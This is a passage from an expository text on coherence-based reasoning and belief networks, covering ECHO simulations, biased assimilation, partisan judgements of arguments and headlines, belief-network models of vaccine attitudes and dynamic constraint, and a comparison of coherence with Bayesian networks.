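| Study finding deterrence: how convincing | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence: how convincing | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study that supported their view, a pattern Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. The opponents had a low opinion of both studies, but they thought the one that contradicted their view was much worse.

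After reading everything, students who supported the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two sides apart, an effect called attitude polarisation. But when they had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards it, even if it contradicted their view. They may have found reasons in the details and criticisms to dismiss results that had at first impressed them.

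Experts can show the same bias. Simon and Read describe a 1977 study in which Mahoney sent an invented article to a psychology journal's referees, whose views on its topic he already knew. Referees who agreed with the results most often recommended acceptance with moderate revisions, while most of those who disagreed recommended rejection or a major revision. Those who agreed also rated the article's methods and presentation more highly.

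### Simulating a supporter of the death penalty

Simon and Read used ECHO to model how a supporter would judge the two studies. Their network has four layers, with a proposition on each side of the dispute in every layer except the last, which has two. After the network settled, the activations were:

| Layer | In favour | Activation | Against | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | I support the death penalty | .76 | I oppose it | −.70 |
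| Belief | It deters murder | .72 | It does not | −.72 |
| Finding | The first study supports deterrence | .50 | The second study refutes deterrence | −.50 |
| Quality | The first study is convincing; it is well done | .28 each | The second study is convincing; it is well done | −.28 each |

Excitatory links connect each layer to the next, and inhibitory links connect propositions that conflict, all with ECHO's usual weights. The evidence unit is linked only to the favourable attitude. Activation spreads from that attitude to the belief that the death penalty deters murder, then to the study that found this, and then to the judgements of that study's quality. The favourable attitude and belief also push the activation of their opposites below zero. This negative activation spreads down the other side, so the second study gets a poor rating although no proposition in the network describes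 a flaw in its methods. The effect weakens with each layer because activation reaches the lower propositions only through the ones above them.

The simulation matches the supporters' ratings well. A simulation of the opponents would reverse the signs, so it would give a positive rating to the study that agreed with their view, but Simon and Read acknowledge that the real opponents were close to indifferent about that study.

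A bigger problem is that neither study has data priority. In Thagard's theory, a reported result has some acceptability of its own, but here only the attitude does. Nothing in the network can oppose the attitude, so the attitude determines which propositions are accepted.

Our rebuilt network reproduces the published activations to within .02 if we put inhibitory links between the two attitudes, between the two beliefs, and between each attitude and the opposite belief. If we then link each study's finding to the evidence unit with the usual weight of .04, the supporter no longer dismisses the study that disagrees with her. She accepts both findings, with activations of .66 and .39, and considers both studies well done, at .35 and .24. She still prefers the study that agrees with her.

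The two versions also make different predictions about a supporter who reads only the uncongenial study. Before she reads anything, "the death penalty does not deter murder" settles at an activation of −.70. Without data priority, the study lowers this to −.73, so evidence against her view makes her slightly surer of it, an effect researchers call backlash. With data priority, the activation rises to −.66, so she moves slightly towards the evidence. These changes are tiny, but they go in opposite directions, which experiments can test.

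### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

Biased assimilation has held up well. Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure online with 118 people. Supporters rated the congenial study as better done than the uncongenial one by 3.2 points (3.1 in the original), and opponents did so by 2.8 points (1.8 in the original). This time supporters gave even the uncongenial study a slightly positive rating (0.8), which fits the version of the network with data priority better than it fits the published version.

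The participants again reported moving apart, by even more than the Stanford students had. But a supporter who says that a study made her more favourable to the death penalty may just be using the scale to show which side she is on, without having changed her opinion. Later researchers therefore asked people for their opinions before and after they read the evidence, and compared the answers. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured change in this way has found polarisation.

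Earlier studies had suggested that the result depended on the measure. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and it correlated with the change that people reported. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) counted a shift from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarisation, but not a shift from neutral to moderate. They found that genuine polarisation does happen after mixed evidence, but not often.

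Ratings of quality may therefore exaggerate how unfairly people use evidence. As Guess and Coppock point out, someone can give a study a low rating and still let it change her mind. If people gave much more weight to a study that supported their view than to one that opposed it when revising their beliefs, reading one of each should move them further towards their own side, but the before-and-after comparisons do not show this.

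### Rating an argument apart from its conclusion

People's beliefs affect how they judge logic puzzles, even though they only have to say whether a conclusion follows from the premises. They don't have to decide how far to trust any data, as they would when rating a study. Simon and Read cite research from 1983 by Evans and colleagues, who used arguments such as "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things". The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. People judged more than 90% of arguments correctly when validity and believability agreed, but typically only 50% to 70% when they conflicted.

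Political arguments are harder to grade, because even the good ones do not prove their conclusions. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments, published in *Cognition*, in which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann tested how people judge these arguments. Participants rated how true they thought eight claims were, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", and how good an argument about each one was. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

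In the first experiment, participants rated good arguments above bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument made about three times as much difference as whether it was good. Stating their beliefs first might have suggested to people that those beliefs were relevant, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. The results were the same.

The third experiment, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, gives the clearest evidence of bias. Some of its arguments were inconsistent, with evidence both for and against their own conclusion. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on both sides gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Because the evidence was essentially the same in both versions, its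 quality cannot explain the difference in ratings.

Two related conference papers give more detailed figures. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) tested 152 people. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, which scored 0.66 points higher than appeals to authority. Agreement made a difference of 1.95 points between people at opposite ends of the belief scale. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested 112 people with good and inconsistent arguments. Quality made a difference of 0.68 points and agreement a difference of 1.2.

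Such comparisons depend on the range of beliefs and arguments tested. The 1.2-point difference is between someone who thinks a claim extremely false and someone who thinks it extremely true, six steps apart on the belief scale. Each step adds 0.20 points, so a neutral reader and a firm believer differ by 0.60, slightly less than the effect of quality. The effect of quality would also have been larger if the bad arguments had been worse. The experiments show that prior belief and argument quality both have large effects, but a ratio such as three to one applies to these materials and scales rather than to human judgement in general.

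Lord and colleagues had suggested that people take congenial evidence at face value and examine uncongenial evidence more critically. Edwards and Smith (1996), who investigated the mechanism behind what they called the "prior belief effect", noted that several other researchers had proposed the same explanation. If it were the main cause here, flaws should have lowered an argument's rating more when readers disagreed with its conclusion. In both conference papers, however, flaws lowered the ratings by about the same amount whichever side the argument was on, so agreeing with an argument did not stop people from noticing its faults.

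The 2025 conference paper tests another explanation, that readers strengthen an argument that fits their beliefs by adding supporting facts from memory. If so, they should later be more likely to think they had read a statement that fits their beliefs, whether or not it was in the argument. In a surprise memory test, belief had no such effect for good arguments, and for inconsistent ones it changed readers' confidence that they had read a statement by only 0.24 points on a six-point scale.

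Coherence offers a more direct explanation. If the link between a claim and an argument for it works in both directions, accepting the claim makes the argument seem better, without extra scrutiny or false memories. This effect would add to the effect of the argument's quality, roughly as these experiments found. But the experiments do not show that a network produces the ratings, and a Bayesian can also have reasons to let prior beliefs affect how strong an argument seems.

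People may also use extra thinking time to compare an argument with their beliefs. *Reasoning about climate change* tests this "belief coherence" account against the view that deliberation mainly helps people reason towards conclusions that suit their politics. The results supported belief coherence for arguments against climate change, but deliberation had no significant effect on how people judged arguments for climate change. Participants may have known those arguments so well that they didn't need to think about them.

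### Political agreement and the truth of headlines

Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, compared the effects of political agreement and truth on what people believe. In early 2020, they showed American adults eight headlines about Donald Trump, mixed with eight unrelated ones. Half of the Trump headlines were favourable to him and half were unfavourable. In the main condition, half were also true and half were false ones the researchers had written. According to Dolan (2024), in *Troubling study shows “politics can trump truth” to a surprising degree*, one of the false headlines was about Trump attending a Halloween event dressed as the Pope.

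The researchers explored about a third of their data first, then tested the resulting predictions on the rest. In this second sample, people rated headlines that suited their politics 1.17 points higher for truth, on a scale from 1 to 5, than headlines that did not, but rated true headlines only 0.51 points higher than false ones. They therefore rated false headlines that suited their politics about 0.65 points higher than true ones that did not. Political agreement also had a larger effect than truth on whether people would share a headline (0.66 points against 0.18).

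Agreement mattered slightly more for true headlines than for false ones (1.27 points versus 1.07). People were therefore somewhat more inclined to reject true headlines they disagreed with than to accept false ones they agreed with.

The bias was about as large among people with a bachelor's degree as among those without one. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no less biased. In the first sample, they were better than others at telling true headlines from false ones only when the truth suited their politics. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* lists extreme views of Trump, one-sided media use and the belief that one's own side is objective as the strongest predictors of bias. These are correlations, so one-sided media use might cause the bias, result from it, or both.

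The effect of truth depended heavily on how implausible the false headlines were. In the first sample, people rated true headlines 0.84 points above the most outlandish false ones, but only 0.14 points above the milder ones. Political agreement made a difference of 1.10 points in that sample, about eight times the effect of truth with the milder falsehoods but only 1.3 times the effect with the most outlandish ones.

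Readers who don't already know about the event also have to judge a headline by how well it fits with what they believe about Trump and the press. Someone who thinks that Trump often behaves badly has a reason to find a new report of bad behaviour more plausible, even if that report is false. The experiment is strong evidence that people judge news by its fit with their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they care more about politics than about truth.

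### Belief-consistent information processing

In 2023, Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff proposed that a single process, belief-consistent information processing, underlies 17 well-known biases. In this process, people search for, weigh and recall information in line with their prior beliefs. They argue that the biases arise when the process starts from one of six fundamental beliefs that people hold about themselves, such as "I make correct assessments of the world".

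Simon and Read independently published their account of biases as coherence-based reasoning in the same year. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) compare the two accounts in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*. In belief-consistent information processing, a belief affects how people judge the evidence. In coherence-based reasoning, the evidence can also change the belief. Suppose Anna says she saw a wolf, but her friend is convinced that there are none near the city. Under both accounts, he might decide that she saw a husky. Under coherence-based reasoning, her report might instead weaken his conviction, or he might doubt both the report and his conviction a little.

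The two accounts are compatible. Belief-consistent information processing allows for a change in the belief, but researchers who study it have often not checked for one. Oeberst and colleagues therefore suggest treating this kind of processing as a special case of coherence-based reasoning, in which only the judgement of the evidence changes.

They predict that the stronger a belief is, the more it should distort new information and the less it should change in response. Their example is a doomsday cult that Festinger and his colleagues studied in the 1950s. When the world did not end on the predicted day, members reinterpreted this to fit their beliefs. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's terms, strong beliefs should behave almost like foundational ones, which are always accepted.

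It is not clear how to measure the strength of a belief. Researchers have measured how extreme the belief is, how confident the person is in it, or how much it matters to her. Oeberst and colleagues ask researchers to compare these measures and to record changes in both the evidence and the belief. They cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues that found different effects for commitment, confidence and relevance to a person's values.

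Weak beliefs can also have a one-way influence. In a 1978 study by Snyder and Swann, participants with no stake in the answer had to find out whether a stranger was an introvert or an extravert. They mainly looked for information that fitted whichever possibility they had been given to test. The law interns in Bonn discounted evidence against a side they had only just joined. Oeberst and colleagues predict that a belief suggested by the situation will have this effect only if it does not conflict with an existing belief and the person does not face clear evidence against it.

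A 2012 study by Hall and colleagues is a problem for this prediction. They showed people what appeared to be their own answers to a political survey, but had secretly reversed some of them. Participants then justified opinions opposite to those they had given. According to the prediction, they should have rejected the suggested belief in favor of their existing one, but the suggested belief guided their reasoning.

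Oeberst and colleagues reply that this may be a special case. The participants had to make sense of a confusing situation, may not have wanted to look inattentive, and had little to lose by going along with the answer. Their original opinions may also have been weak.

Coherence-based reasoning suggests another explanation. When a person sees an answer on her own form, the obvious explanation is that she holds that opinion, and thinking of reasons for the opinion makes that explanation more coherent. If so, the altered form gave people apparently good evidence about what they thought, rather than just a weak suggestion. This account came after the result, though, and the study cannot show whether it is right.

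### Moving towards uncongenial facts

Guess and Coppock's main objection to the 1979 experiment is that everyone read the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group. In their own death penalty experiment, each participant read two reports. Each report supported deterrence, opposed it or did neither, and chance decided who read which. This allowed the researchers to estimate how much each supportive or opposing report changed belief in deterrence on a seven-point scale. The estimates below take participants' earlier answers into account:

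| Participants | Effect of each report supporting deterrence | Effect of each report opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +.30 | −.18 |
| Conservatives | +.11 | −.50 |
| People with extreme initial attitudes | +.15 | −.31 |
| People with moderate initial attitudes | +.25 | −.24 |

Every group moved in the direction of the evidence. Liberals tended to oppose the death penalty and conservatives to support it, yet each group moved more in response to reports that challenged its usual view than to reports that supported it. This may be because they had already heard the arguments for their own side. The sample included only 121 conservatives, so the exact size of their response is uncertain, but they showed no sign of backlash.

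These results favour the version of the ECHO network in which each study's finding has data priority. The version without data priority predicts that evidence against people's views would make them slightly surer of those views, which did not happen. The results also do not support the prediction that strong beliefs hardly change, since people with extreme attitudes responded to the evidence about as much as moderates did. But the test is not decisive, because someone can hold an extreme opinion without much confidence, and few of these participants can have been as committed as the members of a doomsday cult.

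Guess and Coppock found much the same in an experiment on the US minimum wage, which was then $7.25 an hour. Videos arguing against an increase lowered Democrats' preferred minimum wage by an estimated $1.38. Videos arguing for an increase raised Republicans' preferred wage by about 80 cents, though this estimate was close to zero before the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier answers and other differences between them. In a third experiment, on gun control, the only hint of backlash was among people who did not consider the issue important, and it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

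Changing a factual belief does not always change the related attitude. Each report that the death penalty does not deter murder made conservatives about a quarter of a point less favourable to it. Reports that it does deter murder barely changed liberals' attitudes, although liberals had accepted some of the evidence. Their response need not be bias, since someone who thinks it wrong for the state to kill can oppose the death penalty whether or not it deters anyone.

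## Measuring belief networks and predicting what people will accept

Guess and Coppock found almost no sign that a change in a liberal's belief about deterrence puts pressure on her attitude to the death penalty, although it should if the two belong to one network. To predict how much pressure a change will create, researchers need to know which beliefs a person connects and how strongly. In most of the work described so far, researchers specified the links themselves. Other researchers estimate the links from people's answers, then test whether these links predict what people accept or how they will change their minds.

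### How a change should spread

Many of these researchers borrow their mathematics from physics. Dalege and van der Does (2021), in *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs to Explain Belief Change*, give each belief a value b from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and each link a weight ω. The energy of belief i shows how badly it fits with its neighbours:

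H_i = −Σ_j ω_ij × b_i × b_j

Energy is low when positively linked beliefs have the same sign and negatively linked ones have opposite signs. The network's energy is the sum of the energies of its beliefs. This total is harmony with the sign reversed, except that it counts each link twice. So if every value is exactly 1 or −1, the state with the least energy also has the highest W.

The probability that a belief changes to a new value depends on how much the change would alter its energy:

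P(change) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × ΔH_i))

Here β stands for attention. If β is 0, every change has a probability of one half, however badly the new value fits. As β rises, changes that lower the energy become more likely and those that raise it less likely.

Suppose a mother rejects three propositions: that vaccines are safe, that they work, and that her child should have them. She accepts that drug companies hide side effects. Her belief about safety is linked to each of the other three with a strength of .5, and the link to the belief about drug companies is negative. There are no other links, every value is 1 or −1, and β is 1. The table gives the chance that each belief will reverse at its next update:

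| Belief | At first | After she accepts that vaccines are safe | After she stops believing that companies hide side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | 5% | – | 27% |
| Vaccines work | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| My child should have them | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Companies hide side effects | 27% | 73% | – |

Changing her mind about safety creates pressure to change three other beliefs, while changing her mind about drug companies affects only her belief about safety, which will probably stay as it is.

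But the same links make the belief about safety hard to change. If a doctor persuades her that vaccines are safe but her other beliefs have not yet changed, she has a 95% chance of changing back at the next update. The table assumes that the doctor's evidence keeps her persuaded. The most connected belief is therefore the best target for a message only if the message is strong enough to overcome those connections.

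### Three ways to estimate the links

The most common method is to survey a large group and calculate partial correlations across people. These show how closely two beliefs go together when all the other measured beliefs are held constant. *What Is Central to Political Belief System Networks?* (Brandt, Sibley and Osborne, 2019) used seven waves of survey data from New Zealand and found that attachments to political groups and labels were more central to the network than positions on issues.

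Such a network describes a population and may not show how any one person's beliefs are connected. Suppose voters copy their party's positions on guns and abortion. The two opinions will correlate strongly even if no voter sees any connection between them, and changing one voter's mind about guns need not affect her view of abortion. Mark Brandt, a psychologist who has measured both kinds of network, says in an interview with Grossmann, *How we connect our political beliefs*, that he found the way beliefs go together in society does not necessarily match how people connect them in their own heads.

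Dalege and van der Does surveyed the same people four times and subtracted each person's average from their answers before estimating the links between beliefs, so the links reflect beliefs that rise and fall together within people. The researchers still had to assume that everyone has roughly the same links, because four measurements are far too few to estimate a separate network for each person.

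A second method is to ask people directly how their beliefs bear on one another. In *Estimating attitudes toward vaccination*, researchers first asked participants how likely someone would be to accept a vaccine under different combinations of five factors, such as the danger of the illness and the safety of the vaccine. They then asked people about these factors for COVID-19 and flu. The resulting predictions accounted for 53% of the variance in attitudes for COVID-19 and 44% for flu. Direct questions can reveal how one person's beliefs are linked, but they become laborious because 20 beliefs form 190 pairs. People may also invent a connection when asked for one, or fail to notice one that does affect them.

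The third method fits a causal model, in which arrows show which beliefs influence which. Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018) used it in *Articulating lay theories through graphical models* to study what 1,130 Americans believed about childhood vaccines. They measured 14 beliefs, from general worldviews, such as a preference for natural things, to the intention to vaccinate. A program then searched for the set of arrows that best accounted for the correlations between these beliefs, using no more arrows than needed. The researchers ruled out arrows from concrete beliefs to abstract ones.

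They fitted the network to 80% of the participants, then used it to predict each belief of the remaining participants from their other 13 beliefs. Predicted and actual answers correlated at .825. This figure pools all 14 beliefs, so it partly reflects the fact that people agree more with some scales than with others. The correlations for individual beliefs ranged from .30 to .90 and averaged about .68, which is still good.

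An accurate prediction of this kind does not show that the arrows are right, because networks with different arrows can imply the same correlations. Powell and colleagues had to choose the direction of three arrows arbitrarily. The method also excludes loops, so, unlike ECHO, it cannot represent two beliefs that influence each other. If a mother thinks vaccines work partly because she has already decided to use them, the fitted model will represent the whole connection as her belief influencing her decision.

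### Associations instead of explanations

All three methods usually produce links that differ in meaning from Thagard's, which come mainly from explanation. A positive link in an estimated network usually means only that people who accept one belief tend to accept the other.

Weisman and Gibson (2025), in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents' endorsement of COVID vaccines for children*, acknowledge that the links between beliefs in their network probably represent several kinds of relation. For example, the belief that COVID-19 can cause lasting harm to children may imply that it is a severe disease, and the belief that COVID vaccines are dangerous may be part of a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. They cannot distinguish these relations from causal ones with their data.

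The difference matters when somebody offers a new explanation. Suppose a parent thinks vaccines cause autism because her nephew's symptoms appeared soon after a vaccination. A doctor explains that symptoms often become noticeable at the age when children have these vaccinations. In Thagard's theory, the new hypothesis competes to explain the nephew's case, so the belief in harm should lose support. A network of associations cannot predict this unless the researchers measured beliefs about when symptoms appear. One advantage of estimated links is that the programmer does not choose them, although someone still chooses which beliefs to measure.

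### Distrust and scepticism about COVID-19

Priniski and Holyoak (2022), in *A darkening spring*, used correlations to study why some Americans thought COVID-19 was not serious. They surveyed people on Mechanical Turk on 13 March 2020, just before the first wave of cases, and different people in April and May. The analysis covered 628 participants in March and 1,610 later. The table shows how each belief predicted ratings of the virus's severity, with the other beliefs held constant. A negative number means that people who held the belief more strongly took the virus less seriously:

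| Belief | March | April and May |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Democratic politicians | −.61 | −.41 |
| Fear of a COVID-19 vaccine | −.17 | −.23 |
| Distrust of medical organisations | −.11 | −.20 |
| Wish to reopen the economy | not asked | −.26 |
| Belief in a foreign threat | .10 | .00 |
| Suspicion about the virus's origin | −.02 | .14 |
| Conservative politics | .02 | −.02 |

Conservatives took the virus less seriously than liberals, but politics did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for people's other beliefs. A network model would predict this if political identity affects judgements of the virus through beliefs about who is trustworthy. In March, people who wanted to stop immigration to keep the virus out took it more seriously, even though that belief was common among conservatives.

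The strongest link may be largely due to how the questions were worded. One item measuring distrust of Democrats was "Some politicians are making a big deal out of COVID-19 for political gain." Anyone who thinks the virus is mild has a reason to agree, whatever they thought of Democrats before. Priniski and Holyoak call the distrust "preexisting", but they measured it at the same time as the scepticism, so they could not show which came first.

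In March, the simplest model that predicted severity ratings about as well as the full one used only two beliefs, while in the later survey it used five. Priniski and Holyoak conclude that scepticism had become part of a wider network of beliefs through a coherence shift like those in Holyoak's legal experiments. The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence for the links between beliefs. One of the five beliefs, about reopening the economy, was not in the first survey, and the second survey had more than twice as many participants, which makes small effects easier to detect. The estimates for distrust of medical organisations are also uncertain enough that the apparent strengthening from −.11 to −.20 could be chance.

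### Which message about vaccines should work?

A fitted causal model can simulate a message by changing one belief and calculating the effect on the others. Powell and colleagues began with a puzzling experimental result from *Countering antivaccination attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015). Telling people that vaccines are safe did not improve their attitudes to vaccination, but telling them about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella did. A network could explain this if other beliefs, such as distrust of medical research, strongly support their beliefs about safety, while their beliefs about the diseases are easier to change.

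The same team later ran five surveys with 3,196 participants in total. Weisman and Gibson report that the resulting model explained how people revised their beliefs after educational messages and real events, and that it led to a new message that improved attitudes to vaccines. This is better evidence than predicting one answer from others in the same survey, because the researchers used the network to choose a message that then worked. It does not show that they needed the network, since they might have guessed the same message without it.

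Weisman and Gibson applied the method to COVID-19 vaccines for children, using answers from 1,524 American parents. For measles, beliefs about the danger of the vaccine and the severity of the disease had strongly predicted support for vaccination and had been good targets for messages. Beliefs about severity mattered much less for COVID-19. In the simulations, the best targets were the beliefs that the vaccine works and that vaccination protects the community.

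The researchers have not yet tested these messages. Their simulation also moves each belief by the same amount, but some beliefs may be much harder to change with real messages. Belief that the vaccine works correlated at .85 with support for vaccinating children, so the two may be nearly the same attitude. If so, people would resist a message about effectiveness as much as a direct appeal to vaccinate.

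### Potential and felt dissonance

Other researchers use networks to explain when people change their minds. *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* (Brandt and Sleegers, 2021) treats a person's political beliefs as a network whose elements influence one another and also respond to outside events. In a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, Brandt describes simulations in which dense networks, where each belief has many links, produced ideologues, meaning people with consistent and stable beliefs. This happens because changing a belief that has many consistent neighbours rarely lowers the network's energy. The simulations show that dense links would be enough to produce ideologues, but not that real ideologues have them.

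*Networks of beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) adds other people to the network. A person has beliefs about an issue and possibly mistaken beliefs about what her friends think. This creates three kinds of dissonance: between her own beliefs (personal), between her beliefs and what she thinks her friends believe (social), and between what she thinks they believe and what they actually believe (external).

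The theory also separates potential dissonance from felt dissonance. Potential dissonance is the actual inconsistency between beliefs, which the researchers calculate as energy. Felt dissonance is the discomfort of noticing it. When a person is revising one of her own beliefs, it is:

felt dissonance = β_pers × H_pers + β_soc × H_soc

H_pers and H_soc are the potential personal and social dissonance, and each β is the attention a person pays to that kind of dissonance. Someone can therefore hold inconsistent beliefs for years if she never thinks about them together. Most inconsistencies are easier to overlook than the one in Festinger's example, where a man stands in the rain and doesn't get wet.

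Dalege and van der Does had already tested part of this idea on 979 Americans who were at least slightly hesitant about genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Participants answered questions about their beliefs before and after reading a message about safety. Those whose belief networks had higher energy beforehand changed their beliefs more, but the correlations were only .12 for food and .16 for vaccines, so energy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in belief change. After the message, the networks' energy was lower by about a third of a standard deviation.

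Energy did not predict the direction of the change. On average, 46% of participants moved towards accepting the technology and 42% moved away from it. The researchers call moving away "backlash", but answers also drift when people answer the same questions twice. These analyses left out the control group that read no message, so we cannot tell from them how much of the movement, or of the fall in energy, the message caused.

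High energy is also an odd measure of dissonance. The mother in the example has a total energy of −3. If she had no opinion on any of the four propositions, every value would be 0 and so would her energy, so she would score as more dissonant than she does now. Dalege and colleagues defend this by arguing that an extreme belief is less ambiguous and so better satisfies the need for consistency. But energy could then predict change simply because people without firm opinions are easier to persuade.

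The evidence that people feel this inconsistency is mixed. Reported discomfort rose with energy among participants who were neutral or positive about the food or the vaccines, but not among those who were negative. Dalege and van der Does suggest that the negative group felt uncomfortable answering questions from scientists who probably disagreed with them.

The 2024 theory's predictions about attention hold up better. In a survey of 973 people, those who said consistency between their own beliefs was important had more extreme views on genetically modified food and changed them less after reading about its safety. The theory predicts both results because, in it, attention pushes a belief network into a consistent state and keeps it there. However, people with firm opinions may also be more inclined to say they value consistency. In a second survey, of 669 people, those who discussed an issue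 more often with a friend held slightly more extreme views on it.

Researchers are now trying to predict how individuals' beliefs will change. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review, cites work that uses dissonance reduction to predict changes that were not used to fit the model.

### Does changing one belief move others?

When a change in one attitude spreads to related attitudes, political scientists call it dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested for this using newspaper opinion pieces that criticised government waste or interference in four areas: transport, taxes, health care for veterans and banking. The participants were 3,001 people from Mechanical Turk, 2,524 from Lucid, another online panel, and 2,181 members of the political and professional elite, such as congressional staff and journalists. Each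 participant read one article or none, then answered questions about all four areas.

The articles changed attitudes to their own subjects by .42 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk, .22 among the elite and .25 on Lucid. The average effects on other subjects were .004, .01 and −.02. Nine of the 144 individual effects on other subjects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The original paper gave the pooled effect on other subjects as 1.4% of the direct effect, but *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects this to −1.7%, with a margin of error from −8% to 6%.

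This rules out a large general spread, but it is a weak test of a network model. On Mechanical Turk, attitudes to different subjects correlated at only .06. Even if this correlation came entirely from one attitude influencing another, an article that moved attitudes to its own subject by .42 would move attitudes to the others by about .025, too little to detect here. Among the elite the correlation was .22, so attitudes to the other subjects might have moved 22% as much as attitudes to the target. The estimate was 6%, but its margin of error extended to 26%, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

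Coppock and Green's second experiment used more closely related attitudes. Agreement that employers should be able to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians was .44 points higher on a seven-point scale when the question mentioned employers' deeply held religious convictions. Answers to four later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer did not change significantly, although the attitudes correlated with one another at between about .3 and .7, so a noticeable effect had seemed likely. But the extra words changed the question as well as bringing religion to mind, so people may have answered differently about religious employers without changing any of their attitudes.

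The theory of felt dissonance suggests that a change in one belief might spread to a related one if people noticed the connection. Keskintürk's June 2025 essay *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* describes a preregistered experiment that tested this with 2,414 Americans. Some saw information about rising income inequality, and others saw information about how hard it is to move up economically. Half of those who saw either kind of information also read that experts think the two issues may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but did not significantly change beliefs about the other, whether or not people had read about the possible link.

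With the reminder, the estimates were in the expected direction but very imprecise. In one of the reminders, participants also read only that inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility", not whether more inequality means less mobility. Keskintürk adds that almost everyone who runs such trials leaves the results unpublished, so spread may look more common in the published record than it is.

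Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, report the most direct test of whether changing one attitude also changes related ones. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans for each of two experiments and used the answers to estimate a network of attitudes. They then recorded which attitudes they expected to change, and by how much. Later they changed the same people's attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

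This fits the other results better than a claim that beliefs do or don't change together. In the example of the mother, a change spreads easily to a directly linked belief but needs a second change to go any further. Information about measles improved attitudes to the measles vaccine, whereas an article about railways did not change attitudes about taxes. However, a close relationship between topics doesn't guarantee that a change will spread. Inequality and mobility seem closely related, but Keskintürk did not measure whether participants' own networks linked them.

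Changes may spread further outside the laboratory, where pressure can last for years. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* compares American surveys from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Liberals had become more favourable to vaccines for flu, measles and other diseases, and conservatives less favourable. We would expect this pattern if attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine had spread to the others. But people also heard politicians and friends argue about vaccines in general during those years, which could have changed each attitude directly.

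## Coherence compared with probability

Powell and colleagues' network of beliefs about vaccines had one-way arrows and no loops. Networks of this kind can also represent probabilities, and a Bayesian can use them to explain many findings that seem to require a coherence theory. For example, people trust a source less after it makes an odd claim, rate studies more highly when they agree with the conclusions, and prefer to explain symptoms by one disease rather than three. Thagard's theory predicts all of these findings, and so does Bayes' rule given suitable starting beliefs. The two theories differ on what a person has to know to reason well and on which of these judgements are mistakes.

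### Thagard's case against probability

A complete set of probabilities for three propositions has eight entries, one for each combination of true and false. For 30 propositions, it has more than a billion. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed networks that need far fewer. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and the network stores the probability of each effect under every combination of its direct causes, so an effect with four possible causes needs 16 probabilities.

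A Bayesian model can still require a great many probabilities. Thagard gives the example of an ECHO simulation, with 143 propositions, of Copernicus's case against Ptolemy. A Bayesian version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and ECHO's weights would supply rough values for only 469 of them. A sixteenth-century astronomer could say that the earth's motion explains why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards, but he could hardly say how probable this apparent reversal would be if the earth moved and three of Copernicus's other assumptions were false.

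Thagard also thinks that explanation comes before probability. People can judge that one thing explains another without any numbers, and a Bayesian who lacks statistics has to rely on such judgements to choose her probabilities. Making something more probable is also different from explaining it. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but does not explain it, so ECHO would not link the two as hypothesis and evidence.

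Thagard's last argument is that ECHO is easier to run than a Bayesian network. Fifteen of his simulations took less than two minutes in total on a workstation of the time, and larger networks did not need more cycles to settle. Exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. But maximising coherence is NP-hard too, and ECHO only approximates the best division, so it should be compared with approximate Bayesian methods. One such method simulates many random cases and counts how often each proposition is true. In *How do medical researchers make causal inferences?*, Dammann, Poston and Thagard still recommend ECHO as a tractable model of how researchers infer the causes of disease.

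### Turning an ECHO network into a Bayesian one

Thagard worked out what a program would have to do to translate ECHO's input into one of Pearl's networks. He called this program PECHO. It could not simply convert the finished ECHO network, because each two-way link would become a pair of opposite arrows, and Pearl's networks cannot contain such circles. Instead, it would start from the list of explanations and contradictions:

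1. Make each proposition a variable that is either true or false. If several propositions all contradict one another, make them rival values of one variable.
2. Draw an arrow from each hypothesis to whatever it explains. ECHO's weight gives a rough probability for the effect if that hypothesis is true, but someone has to supply the rest.
3. Merge hypotheses that jointly explain something into one variable with a value for each combination. Make the evidence more probable when both are true than when only one is.
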